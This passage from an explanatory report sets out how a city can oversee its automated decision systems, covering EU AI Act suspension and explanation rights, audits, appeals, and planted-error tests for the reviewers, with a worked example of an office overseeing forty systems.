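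Near misses fall outside the definition too, because an incident has to lead to harm. If a clerk restores a wrongly stopped payment an hour before the rent is due, the city has learnt something valuable but does not have to report it. *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, recommends learning from near misses as well as failures. A city can do this without waiting for the law, by counting every correction a reviewer makes.

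These measures protect people only if someone can stop the system. Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system when it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider and the regulator, which can investigate and order the system off the market. An outside body with this power would help fill the gap that Verdiesen found in the armed forces, where no independent institution monitored a weapon during use.

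Plans to suspend the software tend to fail for practical reasons. The manager who can suspend it may also have to meet a target that depends on it, and after a few years there may be no one left who can do the work by hand. A city that wants this option therefore has to keep some staff who are trained to do the work without the software, and should decide in advance what will trigger a suspension, such as errors in more than 5% of a random sample of decisions to stop benefits.

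### After a decision

An independent audit can reveal patterns that no single case shows, such as a higher error rate for women. Under the AI Act, however, providers of most systems on the list of high-risk uses check their own compliance, and an outside body is involved mainly for some biometric systems. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the Act's technical standards and conformity assessments may shift regulatory power to private actors.

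Auditors need data on the characteristics they suspect of causing bias, but data protection law usually makes this data hard to use. The July amendment lets deployers process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. It extends this permission to AI that is not high-risk, and its preamble mentions tools that score applications for permits and licences.

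An audit can still miss a fault if its scope is too narrow. An auditor who tests a loan model on 10,000 old applications, but never visits the office, will not find out that each officer has only five minutes to review a file. The audit report should also go to someone who can act on it. If it goes only to the manager who chose the system, that manager may take no action.

Appeals start with the person harmed, who often knows something the agency does not. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, lets people obtain an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies to most listed high-risk uses when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the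 EU AI Act* adds that EU or national law can restrict this right, and that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the regulator.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, insists that the explanation let people challenge the decision. The mother whose employer filed her wages twice would know exactly what to dispute if she were told "We counted two payments of €2,100 from the same employer on 3 December", but "The system assessed your income as inconsistent" would not help her much. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc has published a more sceptical view, that Article 86 may achieve little in practice because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the existing right in data protection law.

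Few people appeal, and those who do may win only their own case, as happened in Michigan and Australia. An agency could help people who didn't appeal by treating each successful appeal as a possible incident and searching for other cases with the same fault. That search needs the logs, so an agency that deletes them early makes it harder for one person's appeal to help others.

### Planted errors

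Reviewers can pass every audit of their training and procedures and still miss mistakes. Airport security tests screeners directly through threat image projection, in which software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. After the screener marks the threat or lets the bag pass, the software reveals that the image was a test. Managers get a detection rate for each screener, and screeners see threats far more often than they otherwise would.

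Planted images clearly measure detection, but the evidence that they keep reviewers alert is weaker. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez analysed four months of results from airport screeners and reported in 2016 that detection fell on busy shifts, with the decline appearing within the first ten minutes. Managers could hardly have learned this from real bombs, which are rare. The decline also shows that planted images did not keep every screener alert.

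It is less certain whether they improve detection. Wolfe and colleagues had shown that people often miss rare targets, and in 2007 they reported that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped volunteers find rare ones afterwards. The practice worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target, which also produces false alarms. A false alarm at an airport leads to a bag search that takes a few minutes, but in a benefits office it may lead a reviewer to reverse a correct decision.

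An office that reviews automated decisions can measure how many errors its reviewers catch using far fewer files if it plants errors among them. Suppose reviewers catch about 60% of errors and a manager wants to know the true figure to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The sample must contain about 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 370 errors. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, reviewers would have to check about 37,000 ordinary files to encounter 370 errors, and someone would then have to establish which files were wrong. With planted errors, ten reviewers need 37 test files each, which takes a little over four months if each reviewer gets two a week.

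Like the loan officer's test applications, the planted files must look real and include some correct decisions. The office must also remove each one before a payment or letter goes out. Above all, the office can plant only the kinds of error someone has thought of. Michigan's managers would not have planted a case with averaged wages, because they believed averaging was right.

### One office, forty systems

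In a hypothetical city, the oversight office has five employees. The city's departments first report 28 automated systems. The list grows to 40 when the office asks about spreadsheet formulas, modules inside purchased software and AI agents that clerks use on their own initiative.

All 40 belong in the inventory, whether or not they count as AI. For each one, the office records:

- what the system decides or recommends, how often and about whom
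- the worst likely error, and whether the city could undo it
- the official who answers for the system, and the supplier
- who reviews its results and how long they have
- where the logs are, how to appeal and who can stop it.

The office can then sort the systems by the harm they could do and by Green's two considerations, how much discretion is needed and how trustworthy the software is.

| Possible harm | Systems | Examples | Main oversight |
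|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or hard to reverse | 5 | Stopping housing benefit, ranking claims for fraud, allocating emergency housing | A caseworker reviews each adverse decision before it takes effect |
| Moderate and reversible | 12 | Parking fines from cameras, permit fees, waste charges | Appeals, random samples and an audit every two years |
| Slight for any one person | 22 | Sorting post, dimming street lights, ranking potholes for repair | A short audit every four years |
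| Serious, with no way to check | 1 | Predicting which tenants will stop paying rent, without usable logs | Suspension until the department can justify it |

The caseworkers in the first group work for the departments, since five people could not review the whole city's decisions. If the five systems produce 12,000 adverse decisions a year and a proper review takes half an hour, the city needs 6,000 hours of review a year. A caseworker who can review carefully for six hours a day, 220 days a year, provides 1,320 hours, so five caseworkers are enough. Reviewing 300,000 parking fines a year in the same way would take about 114 people. The oversight office tests the five caseworkers with planted errors and checks whether they have the review time stated in the inventory.

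A city can rely on appeals to correct wrong parking fines because it can refund them, but only if someone looks at the appeals together. Suppose one camera's clock is wrong and 2,000 drivers get a fine they do not owe. If 3% appeal, the city receives 60 appeals, which look unremarkable when a dozen clerks handle them one by one. Someone who sorts them by camera can find the fault within minutes, and the city can then refund the other 1,940 drivers without waiting for them to complain.

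Audits are better than individual appeals for overseeing software that schedules pothole repairs. A resident has little basis for appealing against a repair that comes three weeks late, but an auditor can compare waiting times by neighbourhood and discover that the software prioritises streets whose residents report problems online.

If a full audit of a severe system takes 60 working days and happens every year, the five severe systems need 300 days a year. Auditing half of the 12 moderate systems each year, at 40 days each, takes 240 days, and auditing a quarter of the 22 slight ones, at ten days each, takes about 55. The total of 595 days is a little over half of the 1,100 that five employees can work in a year. The remaining days have to cover new systems, incidents, planted-error tests and the inventory itself, which goes out of date whenever a department buys software.

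The office also needs the power to suspend a system without the department's consent, at least until the council can meet. It should report to the council, because a mayor who has promised savings from automation may not welcome its findings. An outside auditor with a fixed term could examine the office's work, starting with the 22 systems it rated as slight, because a system that should have been rated higher could run for four years before anyone looked at it again.
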